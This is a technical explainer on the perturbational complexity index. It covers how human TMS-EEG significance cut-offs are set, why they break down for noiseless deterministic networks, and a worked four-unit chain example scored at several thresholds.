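# Noise baselines and significance thresholds for scoring evoked responses in deterministic networks

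## Why the score needs a baseline, and what a deterministic network lacks

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a number computed from the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, as a guide to whether a person is conscious. Doctors ordinarily judge consciousness by watching whether a patient follows an object with the eyes or obeys a simple command. That method fails for people who are aware but cannot move, such as patients with locked-in syndrome, some of whom can communicate only through vertical eye movements. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI for such cases. The pulse acts directly on the cortex, so the patient does not have to perceive or do anything.

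Researchers have also begun to compute versions of PCI for artificial neural networks. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) did so for agents trained on a task, and warned that the human index suits a system with rich spontaneous activity. In the human procedure, that activity determines which parts of the response count toward the score. Many artificial networks have no equivalent, so whoever computes the score has to substitute something else.

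### From a pulse to a table of ones and zeros

PCI is based on a theory that each conscious experience has many specific features that set it apart from other experiences, and that it does not divide into independent pieces. Casali and colleagues infer that the areas of a conscious brain must affect one another (integration) without all doing the same thing (differentiation). PCI should be high only when both conditions hold.

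In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil near the scalp delivers the pulse. Electrodes on the scalp then record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) for a fraction of a second. The experimenters repeat the pulse, typically 150 to 250 times, and average the recordings. The change in activity that remains after averaging is the evoked response. A computer model works back from the scalp voltages to the currents that probably caused them, at some 3,000 points on the cortex called sources.

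The third step, binarization, turns this response into ones and zeros. For each source and time step, the experimenters compare the response with a baseline, the activity just before the pulse. They write 1 if the difference is larger than a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The result is the binary response matrix, written SS(x,t) in the original papers, with a row for each source and a column for each time step. In Casali's doctoral thesis, *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness* (2011), which developed the method, the matrix has 3,004 rows and 106 columns, or about 318,000 entries, and covers the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

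The fourth step measures how hard the matrix is to compress. One volunteer in the 2013 study scored 0.51 awake and no more than 0.23 in two recordings from deep sleep. During sleep, a moderate pulse produced a brief, local reaction, so the matrix was mostly 0s, while a stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, so the matrix had a large block of 1s. Both matrices compress well because their patterns are easy to describe. Researchers usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest score, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*.

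### Counting words

PCI measures compressibility with a count that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm scans a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and splits it into words. It extends each word for as long as the same run of symbols occurs earlier in the string, and the first symbol that breaks the match completes the word. The number of words, c, is the Lempel-Ziv complexity. The earlier run may overlap the current word, which makes c much smaller for repetitive strings.

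Nagarajan, Szczepanski and Wajnryb, in *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity*, work through the repeating string 001001001… Its first 15 symbols divide like this:

0 · 01 · 001001001001

The first 0 is new, so it is the first word. The next 0 has occurred before but 01 has not, so 01 is the second word. Every later symbol repeats the one three places before it, so the third word never ends. The unfinished word still counts, so the total is three, and it would stay three if the string continued this way for a million symbols.

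An irregular string of the same length comes from Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*. The string is 010011101101100, and it divides into six words:

0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 101100

Here the matches with earlier symbols keep ending. After the first two symbols, the next words are 00, 11 and 101, because none of these has occurred before, although 0, 1 and 10 have. The last word has the longest match. Its first five symbols, 10110, copy a stretch that begins three places back, and only its final 0 differs.

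A matrix can be read in more than one order, so we also have to choose one. Casali's program reads down each column in turn and looks for patterns that earlier columns already contained. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes the same step as flattening the matrix into one long string. The order of the rows, which represent sources, is arbitrary but affects the count. The ideal would be to take the lowest count over all possible orders, but there are far too many to try, so Casali sorts the sources by how many 1s each has.

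### Why the formula divides by entropy

The raw word count depends on the size of the matrix and on how evenly it mixes 0s and 1s. Neither is complexity in the intended sense. PCI corrects for both. Let n be the number of entries and p1 the active fraction, meaning the share of entries that are 1. The source entropy is

H = −p1 log2(p1) − (1 − p1) log2(1 − p1).

This is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands 1 with probability p1. It equals 1 when half the entries are 1, about 0.47 when a tenth are, and about 0.08 when one in a hundred is. A long random string with that mix contains roughly nH/log2(n) words. PCI is the actual count divided by this figure:

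PCI = c log2(n) / (nH).

If one large random matrix has half its entries at 1 and another has a tenth, the second contains a little under half as many words because long runs of 0s are common in it. Dividing by H brings both scores to about 1. Casali does this on empirical grounds, because the active fraction depends heavily on outside factors such as the strength of the pulse and does not track the level of consciousness. Nagarajan and colleagues leave H out, which is harmless because they split each signal at its median, so half the entries are 1 and H is 1.

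The formula holds only in the limit of long strings and is badly off for short ones. The repeating string above, with five 1s in 15 symbols, scores 0.85, and the irregular one scores 1.57. Estevez-Rams and colleagues show that values above 1 can occur even in very long finite strings. If the repeating string is extended to the size of the human matrix, its score drops to about 0.0002, although it is just as repetitive. A score from a small network with a few dozen entries is therefore not comparable with a score from a person.

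A value of H close to zero is also a problem, because dividing by it inflates the score. Casali's thesis accepted only matrices with more than 1% of entries active, which corresponds to H above 0.08. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* set PCI to 0 when H was 0.08 or lower, treating this as no significant response. The 1% is the false positive rate that the statistical test allows. The noise baseline therefore determines both which entries are 1 and how many 1s a matrix needs to be scored.

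### What the baseline does in a brain

A living brain is active without any pulse, and its activity varies between trials, so a single recording would show departures from the average whether or not the pulse had any effect. Averaging over many trials cancels most of the activity that is not locked to the pulse, but some always remains. Casali's thesis therefore also requires that the averaged activity be absent when there is no stimulus, and checks this against the period before the pulse. A departure gets a 1 only if noise alone would rarely produce one as large.

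The Lempel-Ziv count could not do this filtering, because random strings score near the top of its scale, so an unfiltered recording full of electrical static would look highly complex. The filtering removes most muscle activity and random noise before the count, which is why Casali and colleagues hold that PCI assesses only information generated by deterministic interactions within the thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure beneath it). *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* contrasts PCI with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous EEG, which uses the same kind of counting but is measured without a pulse, so there is no pre-pulse period to compare with.

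### A network with no noise

In a deterministic network, the weights, input and starting state fix the activity exactly. An artificial neural network is deterministic whenever it runs with no random step. The same holds for other deterministic computer models. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that rerunning such a model with the same inputs gives identical observations. *Computer Experiments* describes the equation linking input to output as having no random error term.

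This makes possible something no neurologist can do. The experimenter runs the network once undisturbed, then runs it again with the same input and starting state, changing only the activity of one unit at one moment. The second run is a twin run. Write x(i,t) for the activity of unit i at time t in the undisturbed run and x′(i,t) for its activity in the twin. The difference

d(i,t) = x′(i,t) − x(i,t)

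is the exact effect of the perturbation on that unit at that time. Averaging is pointless, since a hundred repetitions would give the same d a hundred times. Nobody can rerun the same second of a person's life without the pulse, and the pre-pulse baseline is a substitute for that impossible comparison.

The human procedure takes considerable work to extract a deterministic response from noisy recordings, while the twin run produces one directly. But the twin run also leaves no noise from which to set a cut-off. Before the perturbation, d is exactly zero in every unit, so Casali's method, which scales each source's response by the variance of its pre-pulse activity, would divide by zero. A significance test compares an effect with what chance could have produced. Chance produces no differences in this network, so every nonzero difference would pass.

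Taking that literally means setting the cut-off at zero. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 travels along a chain of connections, each of which multiplies it by 0.01. After five steps it has shrunk to one ten-billionth, but it is still a real effect and is scored 1, the same as the original perturbation. The only units that stay at 0 are those the perturbation cannot reach and any whose activity happens to be the same in both runs. In a densely connected network, the matrix may fill with 1s almost at once, and H then falls towards zero, just as it does when the matrix is nearly empty. Such a matrix mostly records the network's wiring, that is, which units have a path from the perturbed one and how many steps long it is.

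### Deterministic does not mean constant

A deterministic network's activity can still vary. In a language model, unit activity rises and falls with every word of the text, and a recurrent network's activity can keep changing without input. Fixed rules can even produce sequences that look random. Estevez-Rams and colleagues compared random strings with the binary digits of pi, the square root of 2 and the golden ratio, all of which a short program can compute. Beyond about a thousand digits, the Lempel-Ziv count could not distinguish them from the random strings.

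An experimenter can measure how much a unit's activity varies over time and use the standard deviation to set a cut-off. But this variation is no reason to doubt that d is real. The undisturbed run and its twin read the same input, so they share every fluctuation up to the perturbation, and the subtraction removes these fluctuations completely. The standard deviation is instead a scale for judging whether d is large or small compared with the unit's ordinary range.

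Sacks and colleagues similarly apply statistics to deterministic computer programs. They model a program's output as if it came from a random process, and the randomness represents their own uncertainty about the output for inputs they have not yet tried.

### Whether an effect is real, and whether it is large enough

In a brain, comparing the response with noise establishes that the pulse caused the departure from baseline. It also excludes departures too small to stand out from the noise. This size cutoff is easy to overlook because it is a by-product of testing for causation, and nobody had to choose it.

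A response's score can change even when the response doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a source in the brain fluctuates from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is three standard deviations of the averaged noise. With 150 trials, averaging reduces the noise to about 0.08, so the cut-off is about 0.25 and a true response of 0.2 will usually get a 0. With 600 trials, the noise halves, the cut-off drops to about 0.12, and the same response will usually get a 1. The human cut-off therefore depends partly on how long the experimenters recorded. The network has no noise to average away, so a response of 0.2 and a response of one ten-billionth are equally certain.

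In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues make two objections to these tests. A modeller who changes a parameter already knows that the hypothesis of no difference is false, and the p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) depends on how many runs the modeller chooses to make. White and colleagues give the example of a rocky reef model in which other researchers compared three versions of how lobsters prey on sea urchins. With a sample of about 24,000, the difference between versions was significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵), but the researchers concluded from the output that the choice of version had little effect.

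That model started its runs from random conditions, but a network compared with its own twin has no such variation, so the objection applies even more strongly to it. White and colleagues recommend measuring the size of the difference and deciding beforehand what size would matter. They accept significance tests when the purpose is to imitate an empirical measurement, including its errors, to find out what an observer in the field could detect.

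The advice to decide beforehand is harder to follow for PCI than for reefs. An ecologist can say what loss of seaweed would matter to a reef, but no one can say how far a unit's activity must shift to matter to consciousness. Casali and colleagues didn't need to know this, because they set their cut-off from the noise in their recordings. Their scores for waking and sleeping people depend on that cut-off. Anyone scoring a deterministic network has to choose a minimum size of shift instead, and has no human data to show what a score based on that choice would mean.

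## The human procedure: how the cut-off is computed and calibrated

In people, the analyst sets the cut-off by shuffling the recordings in a way that should make no difference if the pulse did nothing, then measuring how large the averaged activity gets by chance. Only larger responses count as significant. This requires no theory of how brain noise behaves. One version of the test swaps activity from before and after the pulse, and the other reshuffles only the activity before it. The two versions give very different cut-offs in a network with no noise.

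### The swapping test

Casali (2011), in *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness Through the Spatiotemporal Complexity*, sets out the swapping version. The steps are:

1. Average all the trials, which gives one response curve for each of the 3,004 sources.
2. Toss a coin for each trial. On heads, exchange the period before the pulse with the period after it. Then average the trials again. Doing this 1,000 times gives 1,000 permuted averages.
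3. Rescale every average, original and permuted, by subtracting each source's mean pre-pulse value and dividing by its pre-pulse variance.
4. At each time step, find the largest absolute value at any source in each permuted average. This gives 1,000 maxima per time step.
5. Set the cut-off for that time step at the 99th percentile of the maxima, which is about the tenth largest. Mark a source 1 if its value in the original average, ignoring the sign, exceeds the cut-off.

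If the pulse has no effect and the noise behaves the same way before and after it, a swapped trial is as typical as an unswapped one, and the original average is statistically like any permuted average. At any given time step, it then has only about a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off anywhere. If the pulse does have an effect, swapping moves the response into the pre-pulse period in about half the trials. This dilutes the response in the permuted averages, so the original average stands out from them.

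The rescaling in step 3 is meant to give all sources equal weight, because otherwise the noisiest ones would supply most of the maxima. But dividing by the variance, as the step literally says, overcorrects. If two sources have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2, dividing by their variances (1 and 4) changes the standard deviations to 1 and 0.5, so the quieter source becomes the noisier one. Dividing by the standard deviation would bring both to 1. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, which computed PCI for a simulated brain, used the standard deviation, and anyone programming the test from the thesis should probably do the same.

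### Correcting for thousands of sources

Step 4 takes the maximum because there are so many comparisons. If the analyst tested each source separately at the 1% level, about 30 of the 3,004 would pass by chance at every time step. Over 106 time steps, that would produce more than 3,000 false 1s scattered at random, the kind of pattern the Lempel-Ziv count scores highest.

Comparing each source with the largest chance value anywhere on the cortex prevents this. The 1% is now the chance that at least one source passes by luck at a given time step. The correction does not account for the number of time steps, so we should still expect about one of the 106 to contain a false 1.

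The correction makes the test miss weak responses. If the sources were independent and their noise followed a bell curve, a source tested at the 1% level would have to exceed about 2.6 standard deviations of the averaged noise without the correction for 3,004 sources, and about 4.7 with it. The actual corrected threshold is lower because the computer model estimates all 3,004 currents from about 60 electrodes, so neighbouring sources rise and fall together. Still, a 0 in the human matrix often means that a response was too weak to be sure of, rather than absent.

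Casali also tried the test on two responses whose locations were already known. Stimulating the median nerve of the right arm should activate the hand area on the opposite side of the brain, and tones should activate the upper part of both temporal lobes. The test marked sources in those places. An experimenter could run a similar check on an artificial network by perturbing a unit with known connections. Such a check can confirm that the 1s are in the right places, but not that a score computed from them has anything to do with consciousness.

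### The bootstrap version

In their 2013 article, Casali and colleagues call the test a bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by drawing repeatedly from the data. They cite both a paper by Lv, Simpson and Bell on detecting evoked responses with a bootstrap and one by Pantazis and colleagues on permutation methods. Of the later papers, *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes the 2013 test as a permutation procedure, while *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes it as a bootstrap.

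Papers that describe this kind of bootstrap in detail resample only the activity before the pulse. *Breakdown of oscillatory effective networks in disorders of consciousness* used one to test changes in the strength of brain rhythms. It shuffled the values recorded between 300 and 50 milliseconds before the pulse in each trial, averaged the shuffled trials, and took the largest absolute value. It repeated this 1,000 times and required later activity to be significant at the 1% level. For PCI itself, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (Nilsen, Storm and Juel, 2024) set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the largest amplitudes in resampled baselines. The simulated-brain study used a similar procedure with 500 shuffles.

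For deterministic networks, the important difference between the bootstrap and the swapping test is that only the swapping test lets the response influence its own cut-off. Every permuted average in that test still contains part of the response, whereas the bootstrap uses no data recorded after the pulse.

It is hard to tell how much this changes scores in people. The thesis and the article use the same volunteer as their example and report the same three scores. This could mean that the two tests agree closely on these recordings, or that there was only one test with two names, since the thesis adapted its figure from the article's manuscript.

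*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* computed PCI for 1,000 shuffled versions of its data. The bootstrap would have taken too long, so for this part of the analysis the paper set the cut-off at each source's average amplitude, assuming the scores would be essentially the same.

### Why a nearly empty matrix gets no score

When almost all the entries are 0, the word count expected from a random string is tiny, and even a trivial pattern exceeds it.

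Suppose a matrix of human size, with 318,424 entries, has a single 1 somewhere in the middle and 0s everywhere else. Read as one string, it splits into three words: the first 0, the run of 0s that ends in the 1, and the remaining 0s. The source entropy H is about 0.00006, so the expected count is about 1.08 words. One false positive in an otherwise empty matrix would therefore be enough to produce a score of 3 divided by 1.08, or about 2.8, which is four times the highest score that Casali and colleagues found in an awake person.

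At an active fraction of 1%, H is 0.08 and the expected count is about 1,400 words. An extra word then adds 0.0007 to the score instead of 0.93, so a few stray 1s barely change it. Casali's thesis sets a 1% minimum for this reason. The correction for multiple sources makes this rule stricter than it sounds. Chance alone could fill 1% of the matrix on average only if every source passed the threshold whenever any one did. Casali also checked response strength at the electrodes, and every session that received a score had a signal-to-noise ratio above 1.5.

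Later researchers kept these settings. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* used the 1% significance level and confirmed that H was above 0.08 for every matrix. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, from a Moscow team, instead recorded a failed check as a PCI of 0. A doctor who sees a missing score knows that the measurement didn't work, whereas a 0 is counted as the lowest possible complexity. This matters because a pulse over damaged cortex may evoke no measurable response even if the rest of the brain is working. The Moscow team therefore aimed away from damaged areas, and none of their unresponsive patients had a highest score of 0. In an earlier group of 43 such patients, 13 did.

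The rule can require either that more than 1% of the matrix's entries be active or that H be above 0.08. These two forms are equivalent in practice for a brain but not for a network. H is also small when nearly all entries are 1, so a matrix with 99.5% of its entries active passes the first form but fails the second. Casali does not discuss this case, and a magnetic pulse is unlikely to produce it. It could easily happen in a densely connected network with a cut-off of zero, so the H form is the better choice for scoring a network.

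### Scores in people whose state was known

The 1% significance level is a statistical convention, and no theory of consciousness implies it over 5% or 0.1%. The case for it is that the resulting scores matched what researchers already knew about the people they tested.

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries. The table gives their results.

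| State | People | PCI range | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, intermediate sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
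| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

The 110 sessions from awake, healthy people all scored at least 0.44, and the 42 from sleep and anaesthesia all scored 0.31 or less. Scores did not differ significantly with the area stimulated or the strength of the pulse, which ranged from 80 to 160 volts per metre at the cortex. One person also had a session in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. That session scored 0.46, within the waking range, and the person reported a dream when woken.

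This pattern would be less impressive if any complex mental activity raised PCI. Nilsen and colleagues tested 12 volunteers while they counted pulses and again while they held strings of letters in memory. The memory task was harder but didn't change PCI, although it did change a brain response to unexpected sounds that some researchers use as a sign of awareness.

A further check in Casali's thesis used the same binary matrices to compute the total strength of the significant currents and how far they spread from the stimulated site. Neither measure reliably separated conscious from unconscious people. Spread did well under anaesthesia but failed in sleep when the pulse set off a wave across the whole cortex. So the arrangement of the 1s carries information beyond their number and extent.

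Casali replaced the Lempel-Ziv count with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next symbol is given the ones before it. Across 72 sessions, the two scores correlated at 0.89, and conditional entropy also completely separated the conscious sessions from the unconscious ones. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on how one measures complexity. It does not test the cut-off, though, since both scores came from the same 1s and 0s.

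### The consciousness cut-off of 0.31

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, turned these ranges into a diagnostic test. They assembled a benchmark group of 150 healthy volunteers and communicative brain-injured patients, all of whom could report whether they had been conscious during the recording. Some were conscious but cut off from their surroundings, in dreams or under the anaesthetic ketamine. They then looked for the PCI value that best separated conscious from unconscious conditions, and found that 0.31 did so without error. Only scores above this cut-off count as conscious.

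The cut-off classified the people used to choose it with 100% accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the value was picked to suit them. It does show that the two groups' scores didn't overlap. Casarotto and colleagues then ran a harder test by applying the same value to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show occasional signs of purposeful behaviour, 36 scored above it. The Moscow team later repeated the test with the cut-off fixed in advance, and the researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31.

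These results make PCI one of the better-tested measures of its kind, but it is still awkward to use. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group, lists the need for at least 60 electrodes, source modelling and complex statistics as obstacles to routine use in hospitals.

Scores are harder to interpret for patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show only reflexes. Casarotto and colleagues found that 9 of 43 scored above 0.31, and the Moscow team found 4 of 11. These patients may be conscious without being able to show it, or the test may be wrong about them. The Moscow team had six-month outcomes for three of its four high scorers. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. Three outcomes are too few to settle the question, and the patients cannot report what they experienced.

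In everyone who could report, scores above 0.31 went with consciousness. The argument for trusting a high score in such a patient is that the patient also has a human brain, and the doctors use the same kind of pulse and the same analysis. The value of 0.31 applies only to this procedure, including its significance level, number of sources and 300-millisecond window. A different cut-off for the binary matrix would change the scores, and researchers would have to find the consciousness cut-off again. The margin between groups can be thin. In the 2013 data, the lowest score of a minimally conscious patient was 0.32 and the highest of a vegetative patient was 0.31.

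Someone who scores an artificial network can copy every setting in the package but has no comparable evidence that those settings work for networks. Researchers could test the human settings because people fall asleep, wake up and say whether they were dreaming. No network has one state known to be conscious and another known to be unconscious on which to test a cut-off. A language model's claim to be conscious does not help, because the same model may deny it when given a different prompt.

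### What the tests do when there is no noise

Suppose someone runs the human procedure on a deterministic network anyway. They compare an undisturbed run with its twin and use 150 copies of the difference d(i,t) as the 150 trials.

The first obstacle is the rescaling, which divides by a pre-pulse variance of zero. Most numerical software continues without an error message, returning infinity when it divides a nonzero number by zero and an undefined value when it divides zero by zero. The result then depends on whether the analyst divides each permuted average by its own pre-pulse variance or by that of the original average, which the thesis does not specify. Suppose the program ignores undefined values when it looks for the maximum. If the analyst uses each permuted average's own variance, which swapping has made larger than zero, the permuted averages stay finite. The original is infinite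 wherever there is any response, so every nonzero entry gets a 1. If the analyst uses the original's variance, the permuted averages are infinite too, so the original cannot exceed them and every entry in the matrix is 0.

If the rescaling is left out to fix this, the bootstrap reshuffles a baseline of all zeros. Every maximum is then zero, so the cut-off is zero and every nonzero difference passes.

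The swapping test behaves quite differently. In each permuted average, some number K of the N trials keep their original order, and the rest have the response moved to before the perturbation, with zeros in its place. After the perturbation, the permuted average for unit i is therefore

(K/N) · d(i,t).

The factor K/N is the same for every unit. If D(t) is the largest absolute difference in any unit at time t, the maximum in that permuted average is (K/N) · D(t). K is the number of tails in N coin tosses, with a mean of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Its 99th percentile is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so

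cut-off at time t ≈ (0.5 + 1.16/√N) · D(t).

For 150 trials, the exact 99th percentile of K is 89, so the cut-off is 0.59 of the largest difference at that instant. A unit scores 1 if its response is more than about 60% as large as the strongest one.

Nobody designed the cut-off to scale with the response, and the scaling has odd effects. Suppose three units differ from their twins by 1, 0.7 and 0.5 at one time step. The first two get a 1 and the third gets a 0. If all three differences are a million times smaller at the next step, the units get the same scores, because the cut-off has shrunk too. The strongest unit gets a 1 as long as any effect remains, and any unit whose response is less than half the largest gets a 0, even if that response is big by any other standard.

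The cut-off also depends on how many copies the experimenter makes, although the copies contain no new information. It is 0.86 of the largest difference with 7 copies, 0.75 with 20, and about 0.55 with 600, approaching one half but never reaching it. With 6 copies or fewer, no response passes, because more than 1% of the permuted averages keep every trial in its original order and are identical to the real one.

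Swapping dilutes a brain's response in the same way, so without rescaling, a strong response in one area would raise the cut-off for every other area at that moment. Rescaling each permuted average by its own pre-pulse variance counteracts this. Swapping moves part of the response into the pre-pulse period and raises the variance there, so rescaling makes the permuted values smaller.

Analysing the network's raw activity instead of the difference between twins gives a worse result if the trials are still identical copies. The bootstrap runs normally if the activity keeps changing, because the pre-pulse variance is then above zero, but it sets the cut-off too low. Suppose 3,004 units fluctuate independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 150 identical copies doesn't shrink these fluctuations. But the bootstrap shuffles each copy separately,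 so the fluctuations mostly cancel in the shuffled averages, and their standard deviation falls to about 0.08. If the experimenter takes the largest value across units at each time step, the cut-off is about 0.38. The network's ordinary activity exceeds that about 70% of the time, so most of the matrix would be 1s even if nobody had perturbed the network.

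## A four-unit network scored at three cut-offs

A four-unit network is small enough to score by hand, but its score still depends heavily on the cut-off. The units, numbered 0 to 3, form a chain. At every time step, each unit keeps half its value and passes the other half to the next unit. The half that unit 3 passes on leaves the network.

The twin run is identical to the undisturbed run except for a pulse of 1 added to unit 0 at step 0. The units are linear, so effects add up and doubling an input doubles its effect. Subtracting one run from the other therefore cancels the effects of any input they share.

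To reach unit k by step t, a part of the pulse must move on k times and stay where it is t − k times. It can do this in C(t,k) different orders, where C(t,k) is the binomial coefficient, and every step halves it. The difference between the runs is therefore

d(k,t) = C(t,k) / 2^t.

For unit 2 at step 4, 6 orders and 4 halvings give 6/16, or 0.375. The table lists all 32 values, rounded to three decimals. Its last three columns show each time step in binary, with a 1 for every unit whose value is above the cut-off.

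| Step | Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Above 0 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1110 | 1110 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1111 | 0110 | 0000 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1111 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 1111 | 0011 | 0000 |
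| 6 | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.234 | 0.313 | 1111 | 0011 | 0000 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.164 | 0.273 | 1111 | 0001 | 0000 |

The response is a bump that moves down the chain and spreads out. At a cut-off of 0, the matrix shows where the pulse has arrived. At 0.2 it shows the bump passing through, and at 0.4 only the first three steps contain any 1s.

### Counting the words

Joining the time steps end to end gives a string of 32 symbols for each cut-off. The Lempel-Ziv count splits the strings like this:

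Above 0: 1 · 0 · 001 · 1001 · 1101 · 1111111111111111111

Above 0.2: 1 · 0 · 001 · 1001 · 1100110 · 0111001100110 · 001

Above 0.4: 1 · 0 · 001 · 100010 · 000000000000000000000

All three strings begin 10001, so their first three words are the same. The last word of each is unfinished but still counts.

The sixth word of the middle string is the longest copy in it. Its first 12 symbols repeat those nine places earlier. The offset is nine because the bump moves about one unit every two steps, and two steps of four symbols plus one unit make nine places. The algorithm therefore compresses the bump's motion as a repetition.

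Each score is the count divided by nH/log2(n), the number of words expected from a long random string with the same mix. With n = 32, log2(n) is 5, so the expected number is 6.4 × H.

| Cut-off | Entries at 1 | p1 | H | Words | Expected words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 6 | 4.46 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 7 | 6.40 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.54 | 5 | 3.48 | 1.44 |

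### Why the most words give the lowest score

The middle cut-off produces the most words but the lowest score, because it also has the largest divisor. Half its entries are 1, which maximizes H. Lowering the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the expected number of words by 84% but the actual number by only 40%.

The actual count changes so little because four of its words are fixed, three from the shared opening and one from the unfinished ending. Only the remaining two, three and one words reflect differences between the matrices. In a human matrix with more than a thousand words, four fixed ones would make no visible difference.

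The fixed overhead also explains why every score is above 1, the value for coin tosses, even though a bump moving down a chain is easier to compress than coin tosses. The formula is accurate only for long strings, and its error shrinks slowly as strings get longer. *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (Montoya, Cifre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for generated binary sequences whose true randomness could be calculated, the normalized counts stayed above the calculated values.

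An experimenter with a small network can avoid the formula by shuffling the matrix many times and dividing its count by the average count of the shuffled copies. These copies have the same length and mix of 0s and 1s as the original. Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, did this for spontaneous EEG with 50 shuffled copies of each recording. Shuffling corrects the scale of the score but doesn't help the experimenter choose the cut-off.

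The correction for H is optional, and Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015) deliberately left it out in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, when they scanned people watching a film. The volunteers were awake throughout, and the researchers wanted to know how many different patterns the film evoked in absolute terms. In the chain, the cut-offs rank in exactly opposite order with and without the correction.

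The scores also depend on the order in which we read the matrices. Reading the same three matrices one unit after another gives five words in each, and scores of 1.12, 0.78 and 1.44. Casali compared the two reading orders in 116 human sessions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, but in healthy, awake people, reading source by source gave scores of 0.22 to 0.31, while reading time step by time step gave 0.44 to 0.65. Both orders separated conscious from unconscious people, though each would need its own consciousness cut-off.

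Casali's rule of sorting the rows by their number of 1s can leave ties in a network this small. At a cut-off of 0.2, units 1 and 3 have four 1s each. With the most active unit first, the count is seven if unit 1 comes before unit 3 and eight if it comes after, so the score is 1.09 or 1.25 depending on how the program breaks the tie.

### Other cut-offs and the extremes

The three cut-offs do not cover the full range of scores. At 0.3, ten entries are 1 and the string has only five words, because the last one copies 20 symbols from nine places back. The score is 0.87. At 0.6, the matrix contains a single 1, the pulse itself:

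1 · 0 · 000000000000000000000000000000

These three words score 2.34, the highest value so far, although the matrix records nothing about the network's response to the pulse. The human rule that H must be above 0.08 does not exclude this matrix, because one differing entry in 32 makes up 3% of the matrix and gives an H of 0.20. Among matrices with fewer than 100 entries, the rule excludes only those whose entries are all the same.

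A matrix has no score if all its entries are the same, because the string then has only two words, H is zero, and the formula divides by zero. If the cut-off is 1 or higher, nothing in the chain exceeds it and every entry is 0. An experimenter who set the cut-off at 0 and began the matrix at step 3 instead of step 0 would get 20 ones, because the pulse has reached all four units by then.

Setting an undefined score to 0, as the Moscow team did for patients with no significant response, would make the chain's score drop from 2.34 with a cut-off just below 1 to 0 with a cut-off of exactly 1. For a network, it is safer to report the score as undefined and say whether the matrix was empty or full, because an empty matrix means that no effect was large enough to count, while a full one means that every effect was.

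### A cut-off of zero maps the wiring

In the "above 0" matrix, unit k turns to 1 at step k and stays there. This pattern depends only on which units are connected. If each unit kept 90% of its value and passed on 10%, every number in the table would change except the zeros and the initial 1, but the binary matrix and its score of 1.35 would stay the same, so a network that barely transmits the pulse would be indistinguishable from one that transmits it well.

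This is even clearer in feedforward networks, where signals pass through a series of layers and never return. If the experimenter changes one unit in the third layer, the difference is exactly 0 for the other units in that layer and for all units in earlier layers. In later layers, nearly every unit with a path from the changed one differs at least slightly.

Many language models have a similar restriction across the text. A causal mask, a rule built into the network, lets each position in the text draw on itself and earlier positions but never on later ones. Suppose we record 100 units at each of 100 positions and make a change in an earlier layer at position 51. The first 5,000 entries are 0. If all the others differ at all, the string is

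0 · 000…01 · 111…1

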